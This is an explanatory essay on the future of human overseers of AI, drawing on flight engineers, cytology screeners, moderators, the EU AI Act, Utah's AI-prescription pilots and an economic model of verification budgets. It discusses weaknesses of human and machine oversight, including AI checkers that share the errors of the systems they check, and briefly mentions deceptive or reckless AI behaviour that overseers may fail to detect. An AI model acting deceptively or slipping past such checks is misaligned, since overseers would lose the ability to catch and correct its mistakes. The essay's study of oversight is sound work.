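On large propeller airliners, flight engineers managed engine power, watched fuel consumption and repaired aircraft at remote airfields. In 1948 American regulators required a flight engineer on every airliner certified for a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds, citing the aircraft's size and complexity, according to the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981).

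Many flight engineers were mechanics, and pilots took their seat in the cockpit before automation eliminated it. When jets arrived, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted a qualified pilot in the third seat. Time reported that the pilot could earn up to $22,000 a year and a mechanic up to $12,000. Time's *Aviation* reports that some early jets carried three pilots as well as an engineer, and that a presidential commission agreed with the airlines that the engineer could be dropped, partly because jet engines were simpler. Other unions were furious. In 1955 the Teamsters tried to have ALPA expelled from the American Federation of Labor for raiding fellow workers' jobs, according to *Flying the Line Vol 2*, a history of the pilots' union.

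The pilots were then defending a third cockpit job that involved less and less work. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight rule with an assessment of the crew's workload, and it approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. After that, whether these aircraft carried a third crew member depended on what each airline's pilots could negotiate.

ALPA's policy was to demand three pilots, but its members were divided. Delta's pilots had agreed in 1964 to fly the DC-9 with two, and in a poll after the plane's first year in service, only 2 of 75 thought it needed a third. United's pilots held out for three on the 737, partly because junior pilots would otherwise lose their jobs. *Flying the Line* admits that the third pilot had nothing to do, and that the union struggled to get airlines to provide "meaningful duties".

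At Wien Air Alaska, management fired and rehired these pilots every year to keep them on probation. Wien's pilots began a 653-day strike in 1977 over this practice and the size of the crew. They got their jobs back, but a presidential board decided that the 737 would fly with two pilots.

### Two centuries of flights

The unions had a reasonable safety case for a third crew member, who could look out for other aircraft, take over tasks in an emergency and help if a pilot collapsed. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, adds in *Flight Crew Complement* that crew members can check one another's actions, which is also the argument for a second reader.

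In March 1981 ALPA called off a walkout in return for a presidential task force on the question, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. The task force's three members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general. They held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits and analysed 230 accidents from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had linked 74 of those accidents to the crew.

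| Crew-related accidents | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| Per million flights | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews did better per flight and worse per hour, but neither difference was statistically significant. The task force concluded unanimously that a third crew member on the new jets "would not be justified in the interest of safety."

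The accident figures could not have detected a modest benefit. Suppose that two-person crews have 1.6 accidents per million flights and that a third person would prevent one in ten of them, which lowers the rate to 1.44. For an even chance of finding that difference at the usual 95% standard, each group needs roughly:

flights = 1.96² × (a + b) ÷ (a − b)²

Here a and b are the two accident rates per flight. The answer is about 450 million flights for each crew size. American airlines made a little over four million passenger flights in 1980, so collecting the data would have taken about two centuries.

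Some of the other evidence favoured the unions. Two-person crews seemed to report more departures from their assigned altitude, but the reports were voluntary and often didn't give the size of the crew. The third person saw the other aircraft first in 37% of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported and had time to avoid. If three people search equally well, each will be first about a third of the time, so the third person was evidently searching about as well as the pilots. The figure doesn't show how often the two pilots would have seen the aircraft a moment later.

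The FAA could have run a fairer test by putting crews of two and three through the same flights in a full simulator, and the unions complained that it hadn't. Manufacturers and airlines replied that there was no time for this and that real flights were a better guide. McLucas and colleagues recommended considering such studies in future but accepted the existing certification.

Tom Ashwood, a senior ALPA officer, later called the task force a set-up whose result was known in advance. Even if he was right, the published evidence gave the union's case little support. United stopped flying the 737 with a three-person crew in 1981. The Boeing 757 nearly kept a third crew member too, because its first customer, Eastern, had agreed to one under union pressure, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. The union now defends keeping a second pilot. ALPA's *Aviation's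 Safeguard* says rigorous testing had proved the two-person crew safe, whereas the union's own history describes a divided union with no allies left.

AI overseers could lose the same kind of argument. If serious failures are rare, an employer can remove the overseers and see no change for years, whether or not they were preventing anything. Overseers who want better evidence than the pilots had will need to collect it before the dispute, by planting errors or running simulated incidents with and without a person present.

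### The test that replaced most smears

Cytology screeners examine cervical cells under a microscope for changes that could lead to cancer. Abnormal cells are easy to miss because there may be only a few. American rules that followed a 1988 law require laboratories to have a second qualified person re-read at least 10% of the smears a screener calls negative.

If laboratories choose that 10% at random, the second person sees only about a tenth of the missed abnormalities. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration approved two machines to help find more of them. AutoPap scored the negative slides and picked out the most suspicious for a person to re-read. PAPNET showed a person images of the cells most likely to be abnormal. In 1998 the agency let AutoPap clear as many as a quarter of slides without a person reading them.

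Screeners might have worked alongside these machines for a long time, as radiologists have with theirs. A test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers, hurt them far more. A laboratory can now test each sample for the virus and examine the cells only if it finds one. NHS Digital's *Appendix J* puts the expected fall in demand for cytology at 80% to 85%, based on six English pilot sites and studies abroad.

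England had 48 laboratories reading smears before the change. Three closed early, and during 2019–20 the health service moved the work of the other 45 to eight sites. The drop from 48 to eight exaggerates the job losses, because the eight sites are much larger and some staff could move with the work. The expected fall in demand for cytology is a better guide to how much of the task disappeared.

The task is still shrinking. In 2025 England lengthened the gap between tests from three years to five for women under 50 who test negative. *Cervical screening*, the official guidance for laboratories, explains that a negative test for the virus gives reassurance for longer than a clear smear did, because at least ten years usually pass between catching the virus and developing cancer.

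Screeners' professional bodies did not try to save the smear test. The Royal College of Pathologists (2018) raised concerns about how the health service was managing the transition. In *NHS England announce final procurement outcome*, the Institute of Biomedical Science (IBMS) welcomed the choice of laboratories but warned that significant numbers of staff faced "uncertain futures", and promised guidance on retraining. NHS England confirmed that the usual legal protections for staff whose work moves to another employer would apply, according to IBMS's *Implementation of Primary HPV cervical screening in England*. It is hard to see what else the professional bodies could have asked for, since the screeners' job was to prevent cancer and the new test prevents more of it.

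Well before the test arrived, the announcement made it hard for laboratories to keep or recruit people for a job that was about to disappear, and women waited longer for results. By December 2017 some laboratories were missing the national target of 14 days, according to Public Health England's *New guidance to help cervical screening providers reduce cytology backlogs* (2017). The pilot sites had to take on more HPV testing early to free people to read smears elsewhere. An employer that tells its AI auditors a machine will replace them in two years may likewise lose the good ones long before then.

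The American re-reading rule shows a limit of any mandate tied to volume. Re-reading 10% of smears is much less work when there are far fewer smears, even if the rule stays the same. Similarly, a rule that people must recheck 5% of a machine checker's decisions would require much less work if the employer found a way to make most of those decisions unnecessary.

### Moderators and raters

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. They mostly judge what people write, so only some of them, such as those who review software's decisions, oversee AI. But their work is much like a rater's, because both apply a company's written guidelines to one item after another, often for an outside contractor.

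TikTok cut hundreds of moderators in 2025, according to TechSpot's *TikTok lays off hundreds of content moderators, replaces them with AI*. It had dismissed 500 employees in Malaysia the year before. Workers in Berlin held a one-day strike in July 2025 over about 150 jobs, the entire local trust and safety department. TikTok said that AI finds and removes over 85% of the content the company takes down for breaking its rules. That figure doesn't include harmful posts that stayed up or show how many removals were mistakes.

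Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use fewer outside moderators from companies such as Accenture (Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026)), a change it expected to take "the next few years" (RTÉ). By June, AI had replaced about half of human moderation on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta was aiming for more than 90% by late 2026, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026). People still make the higher-level decisions, such as those on account appeals and reports to the police (EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*).

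AI can replace raters in a similar way. A developer can give a model written principles, have it choose the better of two answers, and use those choices to train another model. People still write the principles, but they no longer need to compare every pair of answers. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that many people who helped train AI models now seem likely to lose their jobs.

Demand has partly moved to subject specialists. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had dismissed about 500 general annotators, who label data and rate answers. The company said it would make its team of specialist tutors ten times larger. Most of those jobs require a background in a field such as medicine or finance, so they don't help many of the people who were dismissed.

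The cuts have also reached employees whose work is closer to safety review. Meta's staff used to assess the risks of new product features before release. Internal documents that NPR obtained showed that AI would take over many of these assessments, including ones on AI safety and risks to young people, according to Fortune (2025). Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, thought some automation would help but too much would lower the quality of review. Later that year, Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for product told the risk organisation that it needed fewer roles because of automation, according to midian182's *Meta openly links fresh layoffs to AI-driven automation*.

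None of these decisions went to a task force or an arbitrator. Airline pilots delayed the loss of the third cockpit seat for more than a decade because they could ground the fleet. Moderators who strike have far less leverage, because the software keeps removing posts and a contractor's employees may not have a dispute with the company that made the decision.

### What the survivors had

| Occupation | Legal protection | Knowledge that others lacked | Other work to move to | Need for the check |
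|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineers | Weight rule, dropped in 1965 | Little, once pilots had trained for the seat | Flying, for those who were pilots | Fell as aircraft became simpler to run |
| Cytology screeners | In the US, a rule on re-reading smears | A lot | Some, after retraining | Expected to fall by 80–85% in England |
| Moderators and general raters | Little | Little, since companies write the guidelines | Appeals or specialist rating, for a few | Continues, but software does more of it |
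| Pharmacists | Licence and reserved tasks | A lot | Clinical work | Continues |
| Financial auditors | Mandatory audits | A lot | Advisory work, within limits | Continues |
| Radiologists | In the US, a doctor must interpret mammograms | A lot | Advising doctors and seeing patients | Growing |

Cytology screeners had specialised knowledge and, in America, a rule that created work for them, but neither helped when the test changed. Workers in the jobs that survived also had both, but their judgment was still needed and they had other valuable work close at hand. Six cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, and the jobs that disappeared also had fewer powerful allies. Still, the cases suggest that a licence or a mandate gives a job little protection by itself.

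General raters are in the worst position among human overseers. They have almost no legal protection, and a model can follow the same guidelines that others write for them. Red-teamers have more unwritten knowledge, but auditing agents are learning to do much of their work. A red-teamer with expertise in biology or banking has other job options, much like xAI's specialist tutors.

Operators, like flight engineers, watch a system that rarely fails, and employers may keep so many of them only because a rule or contract requires it. When the system gets more reliable, employers will ask for proof that the second person in the control room prevents accidents, and accident statistics will rarely provide it. An operator who can also run the service when the software fails has a better case for keeping the job than one who only watches a screen.

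Safety staff inside AI companies usually have deep technical knowledge and can move into research, so they may keep their careers even if they lose the checking work. Their authority is less secure, because no outside rule stops an employer from automating a review, as Meta did. Independent auditors can take on more related work, such as investigating incidents, but Britain's voluntary code gives them weaker protection than the old weight rule provided.

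Any of these overseers could also lose work the way cytology screeners did. If the lender replaced its AI model with a short table of points that any clerk could add up, its auditors would no longer have to search thousands of decisions for strange behaviour. They would still have to check whether the table was fair. Similarly, a formal proof that software never reads a certain field would end the need to test whether it does.

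This seems much harder for the faults that worry safety researchers most. The HPV test works because nearly all cervical cancers share one cause, which a laboratory can detect years before the disease develops. Deceptive or reckless behaviour in an AI model may have many causes, and nobody has found a single early sign that would let an overseer skip the rest of the examination.

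## Does the law guarantee human overseers a job?

The law gives human overseers some protection but seldom guarantees them a job. From December 2027, the European Union will require companies to assign people to oversee many high-risk AI systems, but it won't specify how many people or how much time they must spend. Under a company's agreement with the state of Utah, physicians will check less of an AI system's work as it treats more patients. Bills in the US Congress that would create work for evaluators have not passed.

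### What Europe will require

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The duty covers only high-risk systems, such as those that assess people for loans, jobs or public services. The hypothetical lender is a deployer, and whoever built its loan system is the provider.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the official text (European Commission, *Article 14*), those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, override any output and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

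The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, here the lender, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. If the lender has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the regulator. This gives an auditor some leverage, because after a written warning the lender can hardly claim that it had no reason to suspect a risk.

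A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the rules leave open most of what matters to the occupation. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 defines competence, requires a degree, licence or exam, or sets a minimum time per case. Article 14 sets a number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even there, EU or national law can waive the second person for police and border work. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to "organise its own resources".

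The Act also doesn't specify whether AI can help with oversight, or how much. Laux (2023) pointed this out about the draft in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, and it is still true of the final text. Laux thinks some machine help may be necessary, because auditing a complex AI system is hard for an unaided person. The lender could probably comply by keeping one trained auditor who reads a machine checker's reports and can switch the loan system off. A regulator might decide that this wasn't effective oversight, but the Act contains no staffing figure it could cite.

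The European Parliament wanted Article 14 to say that people should not interfere with a system if doing so would increase the risks or make it perform worse. The final text is more favorable to human overseers. It omits this exception, so they must be able to override the system even where it is usually right.

### When the duties start

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to cover systems like the lender's from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) put the delay into law in July.

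The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

If the lender's system is in use before December 2027, the rules won't apply until somebody significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Software changes often, so many of these exemptions may not last, but companies will have a reason to put systems into use before the deadline and to describe later updates as minor.

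The July amendments did not change Articles 14 and 26 but weakened the rules around them. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to help staff learn about it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission can also limit the Article 14 duty for some regulated products if other product laws protect people equally well.

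The standards that should explain how to oversee a system are still missing. On a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Laux said that the international standards body ISO was writing one on human oversight but was not close to finishing it. Laux also worried about compliance by checklist, where an employer hands someone two sheets of paper on bias and errors and ticks a box for training. Testing the person afterwards would show whether the training worked, but it is slower and costs more.

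### A protected post in data protection

European law has created an independent oversight job before. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, and so must companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data about them on a large scale. The officer advises the organisation, checks whether it obeys the law and deals with the regulator. A year after the GDPR took effect, the IAPP estimated that about 500,000 organisations had registered an officer, so legislation can create an occupation quickly.

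| | Data protection officer | Human overseer under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Expert knowledge of data protection law and practice | "Necessary competence", with no definition |
| Instructions | The employer may not tell the officer how to carry out these tasks | No rule |
| Dismissal | The employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job | No specific rule, though whistleblower law protects people who report breaches |
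| Reporting line | The highest level of management | No rule |
| Power over the system | Can advise, but can't stop the use of data | Must be able to override outputs and halt the system |

The AI overseer has more power than the officer but much less independence. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to stop the lender's system, but the lender could replace an overseer who did so with someone less likely to intervene, unless ordinary employment law prevented it.

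National law can make a data protection officer harder to dismiss. In 2018 Leistritz, a German engineering company, gave its officer notice because it planned to outsource the work. German law allowed it to dismiss an officer only for a serious reason, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a country may offer this protection as long as it doesn't undermine the GDPR's aims. A company that wanted to replace an overseer with a machine checker would probably give a similar reason.

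However, the GDPR protects few people in each organisation. Companies in a group can share a data protection officer, who can be a contractor or have other duties. The law doesn't protect the people who help the officer. If the lender had to give its chief auditor the same protection, the other five auditors would be no safer.

### Utah's shrinking check

Utah lets companies test AI services that state law would otherwise forbid. In October 2026 it added three pilots, covering acne prescriptions, prescription refills, and pelvic floor therapy care plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In the acne pilot, Nolla Health's AI system writes a patient's first prescription, choosing from a short list of skin treatments.

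Physicians supervise the AI in Utah's initial-prescription pilot in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review each decision afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

The amount of human work depends on the size of that sample. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, ends with a random check of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If Nolla's physicians also check 10%, and each patient gets one prescription, then for N patients (500 or more):

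reviews per patient = (500 + 0.1 × (N − 500)) ÷ N

| Patients so far | Physician reviews so far | Average reviews per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 0.55 |
| 5,000 | 950 | 0.19 |
| 50,000 | 5,450 | 0.11 |

If a review takes three minutes, checking every prescription for another 10,000 patients would take 500 hours, and checking a tenth of them would take 50. With a fixed sample, say 20 prescriptions a week, the work would not grow, but the share checked would fall from a tenth with 200 patients to a hundredth with 2,000. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain a wrong one in only about 18% of weeks.

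Physicians' workload per patient stays the same until the 500th patient, but they lose authority earlier. From the 101st patient on, they can no longer stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient and can only correct it afterward.

The thresholds are based on the number of patients, not the number of mistakes. If physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, they could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 3%. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. That might be good enough for acne cream, but a similar rule for riskier drugs should also depend on the errors physicians find, and should restore the full check if they find too many.

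Doctronic's early results suggest that physicians reviewing its recommendations would question some of them. Over five months, physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At that rate, they would question about 90 of every 1,000 recommended renewals if they reviewed them all, and about nine if they reviewed 10%. Many of the objections may have been overcautious, since in 97% of cases at least one of two physicians thought that renewal was appropriate. But that measure favors Doctronic, because it counts a renewal as appropriate even when one of the two physicians objected.

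Doctronic's pilot also reduces physician review in stages. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In later phases, the AI will decide without a physician seeing the prescription, but a Doctronic physician will still be listed as the prescriber, according to Drug Topics (2026).

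The contract with Nolla puts more of the responsibility on the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the service and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. The agreement also provides for state-vetted outside auditors, which creates a small amount of new work for human overseers.

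The agreement lasts 12 months, and its oversight methods are set out in Nolla's own proposal. The company, the state's AI office and its licensing division can change those methods in writing if all three sign. The physicians have no vote as a profession, and the legislature doesn't have to approve the change. British pharmacists' clinical check is similarly easy to change because it rests on guidance.

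### Bills in Congress and a British promise

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the policy publication Transformer. None is law. Each would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most for human overseers, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would see what internal safety staff see without depending on the company for their salaries. But the proposal is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would also create work for people who can evaluate one.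 Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have less to enforce.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) in The Next Web.

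Leaving out the licence has an advantage, because few people can test an advanced model and a licensing exam might keep some of them out for years. But a licence would strengthen evaluators' refusals, as it does pharmacists', and require a qualified person to do the work. Without one, a firm that runs mostly on auditing agents could compete for the same contracts. Anthropic sells the kind of model that such a firm would use.

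These proposals concern a handful of companies, so even the strongest would create few jobs compared with the number of people who oversee AI in banks and hospitals.

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that covers human oversight, among other things. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee requested in September. A country could keep a promise of human control with a few officials who can shut a system down, so we can infer little from it about how many overseers anyone will employ.

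### Overseers who take the blame

A mandate can also create bad jobs. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its maker. Laux gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people first blamed on the pilots, though an automated system had kept pushing the nose down.

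Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* discusses a case in which an overseer faced criminal charges. One of Uber's experimental self-driving cars hit and killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify her correctly. The employee behind the wheel had been watching a talent show. Uber settled with her family, and the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

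Watching television at the wheel is hard to defend, so the blame wasn't entirely misplaced. But people's attention reliably drifts when they supervise a machine that seldom fails, and Uber designed a job that required constant attention. Htin argues that when regulators require a task that people can't reliably perform, they are in effect requiring people to break the law. Social workers who use predictive software can be blamed for ignoring the data if they override it and a child comes to harm, or for enforcing a bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

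Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made the broader case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies may then do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. Green proposes that the agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then let the public review the decision.

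Under the GDPR, a nominal overseer can be useful to an employer. The regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by a machine. Critics whom Laux cites worry that a company could escape the rule by having someone rubber-stamp the result, though European regulators responded that the human's involvement must be more than a token gesture. Goldenfein argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* that firms not only comply with oversight requirements but also use them to manage their liability.

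This charge applies less to the AI Act in one respect, because its fines fall on companies. An overseer can still lose their job or reputation, or be convicted of a crime. Companies may also struggle to identify the overseer. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, writes that dismissed senior staff are returning as contractors, often at a higher rate, to supervise the software that replaced them. McClune gives no figures for how common this is.

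Htin would rather have courts penalise employers for badly designed oversight. American courts often judge negligence with the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge, under which a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution and:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose someone sues the lender because its auditors see the machine's verdict before they judge a case. On the earlier figures, this lets through 6.1 bad decisions each quarter, compared with 2.9 if the auditors work blind. If a bad decision does $5,000 of damage, the 3.2 extra ones cost $16,000, or $1.60 for each of the lender's 10,000 decisions. The lender would be negligent only if having auditors work blind added less than that to the cost of each decision. An extra minute of an auditor's time could easily cost $1.60, so the lender might well win. A hospital would find it much harder to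 win under the same formula, because its mistakes can kill people.

### Planning for overseers who fail

Laux accepts much of Green's evidence but would keep human overseers and design their jobs on the assumption that some will be incompetent or have bad incentives. The idea comes from democratic theory. People can trust a government partly because its elections, courts and limited terms are built on distrust of whoever holds office.

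Laux also distinguishes people who can change a decision before it takes effect from those who can only correct it later. Utah's physicians move from the first group to the second at the 101st patient, while the lender's auditors have always been in the second.

Laux proposes six principles. They are meant mainly for public bodies, but most would work at the lender:

| Principle | What it might mean at the lender |
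|---|---|
| Justification | Auditors give reasons when they clear or stop the system |
| Periodical mandates | Each auditor serves a fixed term and then moves on |
| Collective decisions | No auditor can clear the system alone |
| Limited competence of institutions | The team that runs the system does not also audit it |
| Justiciability and accountability | A refused applicant can challenge the auditors' finding |
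| Transparency | The lender publishes how often its auditors intervene, and why |

These principles would do more for the occupation than Article 14 does. Collective decisions require at least two people, and separating the audit from the operation stops the lender from giving both jobs to one employee. The exception is the periodical mandate, which may keep auditors independent but also denies them the security of a permanent post. A fixed term during which the employer can't dismiss the auditor would be a reasonable compromise.

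The principles don't make anyone better at finding errors, and a published record of interventions could reward people for intervening when they shouldn't. The evidence Green demands is therefore still needed, and planting errors is one way to get it.

### A post, a signature or the power to stop

A signature is the easiest thing for a law to secure, because it costs an employer little and a regulator can check it quickly. Such a rule can last for decades, as the mandate for financial audits has. But a signature doesn't show that the signer examined anything, and Doctronic's later phases will attach a physician's name to decisions that a machine made alone.

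Creating a post gives the named person time and standing. The law can protect a post from the employer, as it does for data protection officers, and similar wording would suit a chief AI overseer. That would protect one job, or part of one, in each organisation. Requiring a minimum amount of checking, like the 5% in Wisconsin's pharmacy pilot, would protect more jobs, but Utah's agreement takes the opposite approach.

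The power to stop a system matters most for safety, but it may create the fewest jobs because one person on call could hold it for several systems. Article 14 requires a stop button but doesn't protect the person who presses it. The EU could fix this by borrowing from the GDPR and forbidding employers to dismiss or penalise an overseer for stopping a system in good faith.

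## Who will pay for human overseers and train their successors?

Companies will pay for human overseers mainly where unchecked mistakes cost them money, and even there they could spend less on them as machine checks get cheaper. Donors and governments fund some independent evaluators, mostly on a small scale. It is also unclear where the next overseers will come from, because AI is taking over the routine work that beginners learn from, and some experts are now paid to teach AI systems to do their work.

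### How a company decides what to spend

A verification budget is what an organisation is willing to spend on checking what its AI systems do. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model of how companies set it. In their model, growing computing power makes it ever cheaper for AI to do a task, but checking the result still takes an experienced person's time:

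cost of checking = wage × time until a mistake shows ÷ checker's experience

A programmer finds out within seconds that code doesn't run, while an investor may wait years to find out that a company was a bad bet. Whoever approved the work is answerable for it during that wait. Experts can lower the cost of oversight by recognising a bad bet early, but their wages may rise faster than their speed.

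The company chooses its budget, B, to make this total as small as possible:

total cost = C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × A

C(B) is the cost of the checks. A is the amount of work the AI does, and s is the share of that work the company verifies, which rises with B. Alignment, τ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the AI's work matches what people intended. ℓ is what the company itself loses on each unit of unverified, misaligned work, through lawsuits, fines, insurance premiums or a damaged reputation.

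The company keeps adding checks until another dollar of checking saves only a dollar of liability. If ℓ rises, each extra check saves more, so the company buys more. If ℓ is close to zero, the second part of the total almost disappears, and the company spends as little as it can. Customers or the public then bear the harm from bad work.

By the same formula, a company should spend more on checks if it uses more AI and less if its AI is better aligned. Safety staff who make a model more trustworthy therefore weaken the case for their own budget. Companies also have a reason to wait for others to spend on checks first, since the resulting tools and lessons help competitors too.

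Catalini and colleagues have not fitted the model to data, so it can suggest whether a budget will rise or fall, but not by how much. They also assume that verified work is harmless, which is optimistic because people and machines miss many errors in work they have examined.

### Machine checks and false confidence

When a machine can do the checking, a company will use whichever check is cheaper:

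cost of checking = the smaller of (wage × time until a mistake shows ÷ experience) and (ξ ÷ K)

Here ξ is the computing that a machine check needs and K is the computing power available. As K grows, each machine check uses a negligible share of it, so the company can check more tasks by machine. Its records then show a stable or rising share of verified work, even if it has dismissed its human checkers.

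Those records can't show the mistakes that the AI and its checker both make. Catalini and colleagues represent shared errors as a penalty, κ, that speeds up the AI's drift away from what people intended. With the penalty included, alignment settles at:

τ = T ÷ (T + κ × η × G)

T is the human effort that goes into steering and checking, η is the rate of drift, and G is the gap between the work AI can do and the work people can afford to verify. κ is 1 when people do the checking and is assumed to be much larger when AI does it.

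If T and η × G are both 0.2, alignment settles at 0.5 with human checking. If machine checks halve the measured gap but the penalty κ is 5, alignment settles at 0.29, even though the company's coverage appears to improve. In this formula, machine checking helps only if it shrinks the gap by a larger factor than κ. If it closed the gap completely, there would be no drift however large κ was, so the warning applies only if some gap remains.

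Nobody has measured κ. Leading models' errors are highly correlated, which is a good reason to expect a penalty but doesn't show how large it is. Setting κ at 1 for people also ignores automation bias.

### What happens when checks get cheaper

The model doesn't fix how quickly spending on checks reduces liability, so a worked example needs an assumption that is not in the paper. Suppose a company's total cost is:

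total cost = B + L × e^(−B/b)

L is the liability the company would face if it checked nothing, and each time it spends b on checking, it removes 63% of the remaining liability. The sum of its spending on checking, B, and the remaining liability is smallest when B = b × ln(L/b), which leaves a share b ÷ L of the work unverified. If L is no larger than b, the company spends nothing on checking.

With L at $10 million and b at $1 million, the company spends $2.3 million and verifies 90% of its AI's work. If machines cut b to $0.1 million, it spends $0.46 million, or 80% less, and verifies 99%. KPMG reasoned similarly when it pressed its own auditor to pass on savings from AI.

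Cheaper checks don't always mean smaller budgets. With this curve, a company that verifies less than 63% of its work spends more when the price falls slightly, because checks that used to be too expensive become worth buying. Growth in the use of AI can also offset the savings. If the company gave its AI five times as much work, and both L and b rose fivefold, the budget would return to $2.3 million.

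That money need not go to people, though. Suppose the machine checker shares some of the AI's errors, so a tenth of the liability remains in the work it has verified. After the company spends its $0.46 million, $0.1 million of liability remains in the unverified work and $0.99 million in the verified work. The company could then hire people to check all the work at the old price, with b at $1 million. Applying the same formula to the remaining $1.09 million gives a budget for human checkers of only about $90,000.

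| Liability with no checks | Spent on machine checks | Liability left after them | Spent on people | People's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.46 million | $1.09 million | $0.09 million | 16% |
| $20 million | $0.53 million | $2.09 million | $0.74 million | 58% |
| $50 million | $0.62 million | $5.09 million | $1.63 million | 72% |

Doubling liability from $10 million to $20 million raises spending on machines by 15% and spending on people about eightfold. This holds only if the company knows about the shared errors. If it trusts its measured coverage, it will think that only $0.1 million of liability remains and spend nothing on people. The example also assumes that people find the machine's misses as easily as any other error, which is realistic only if they read blind.

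### Companies as paymasters

Companies that use AI already pay for a lot of checking, much of it outside any oversight budget. In 2023, an AI-written summary in the Norwegian newspaper VG wrongly reported that someone had shot the footballer Erling Haaland, who had posed as a Viking for a photographer. Trattner (2026), in *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*, writes that an editor now reads every summary before publication at the newspapers he works with. He also cites a poll of more than 2,000 American workers, in which 57% of managers had fixed or redone work by colleagues who relied too heavily on AI.

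Checking AI output alongside other duties is human oversight, but it is an unreliable source of jobs. An editor who checks summaries this way may get no extra pay, and a manager can reduce the time for checking without abolishing a post or telling anyone.

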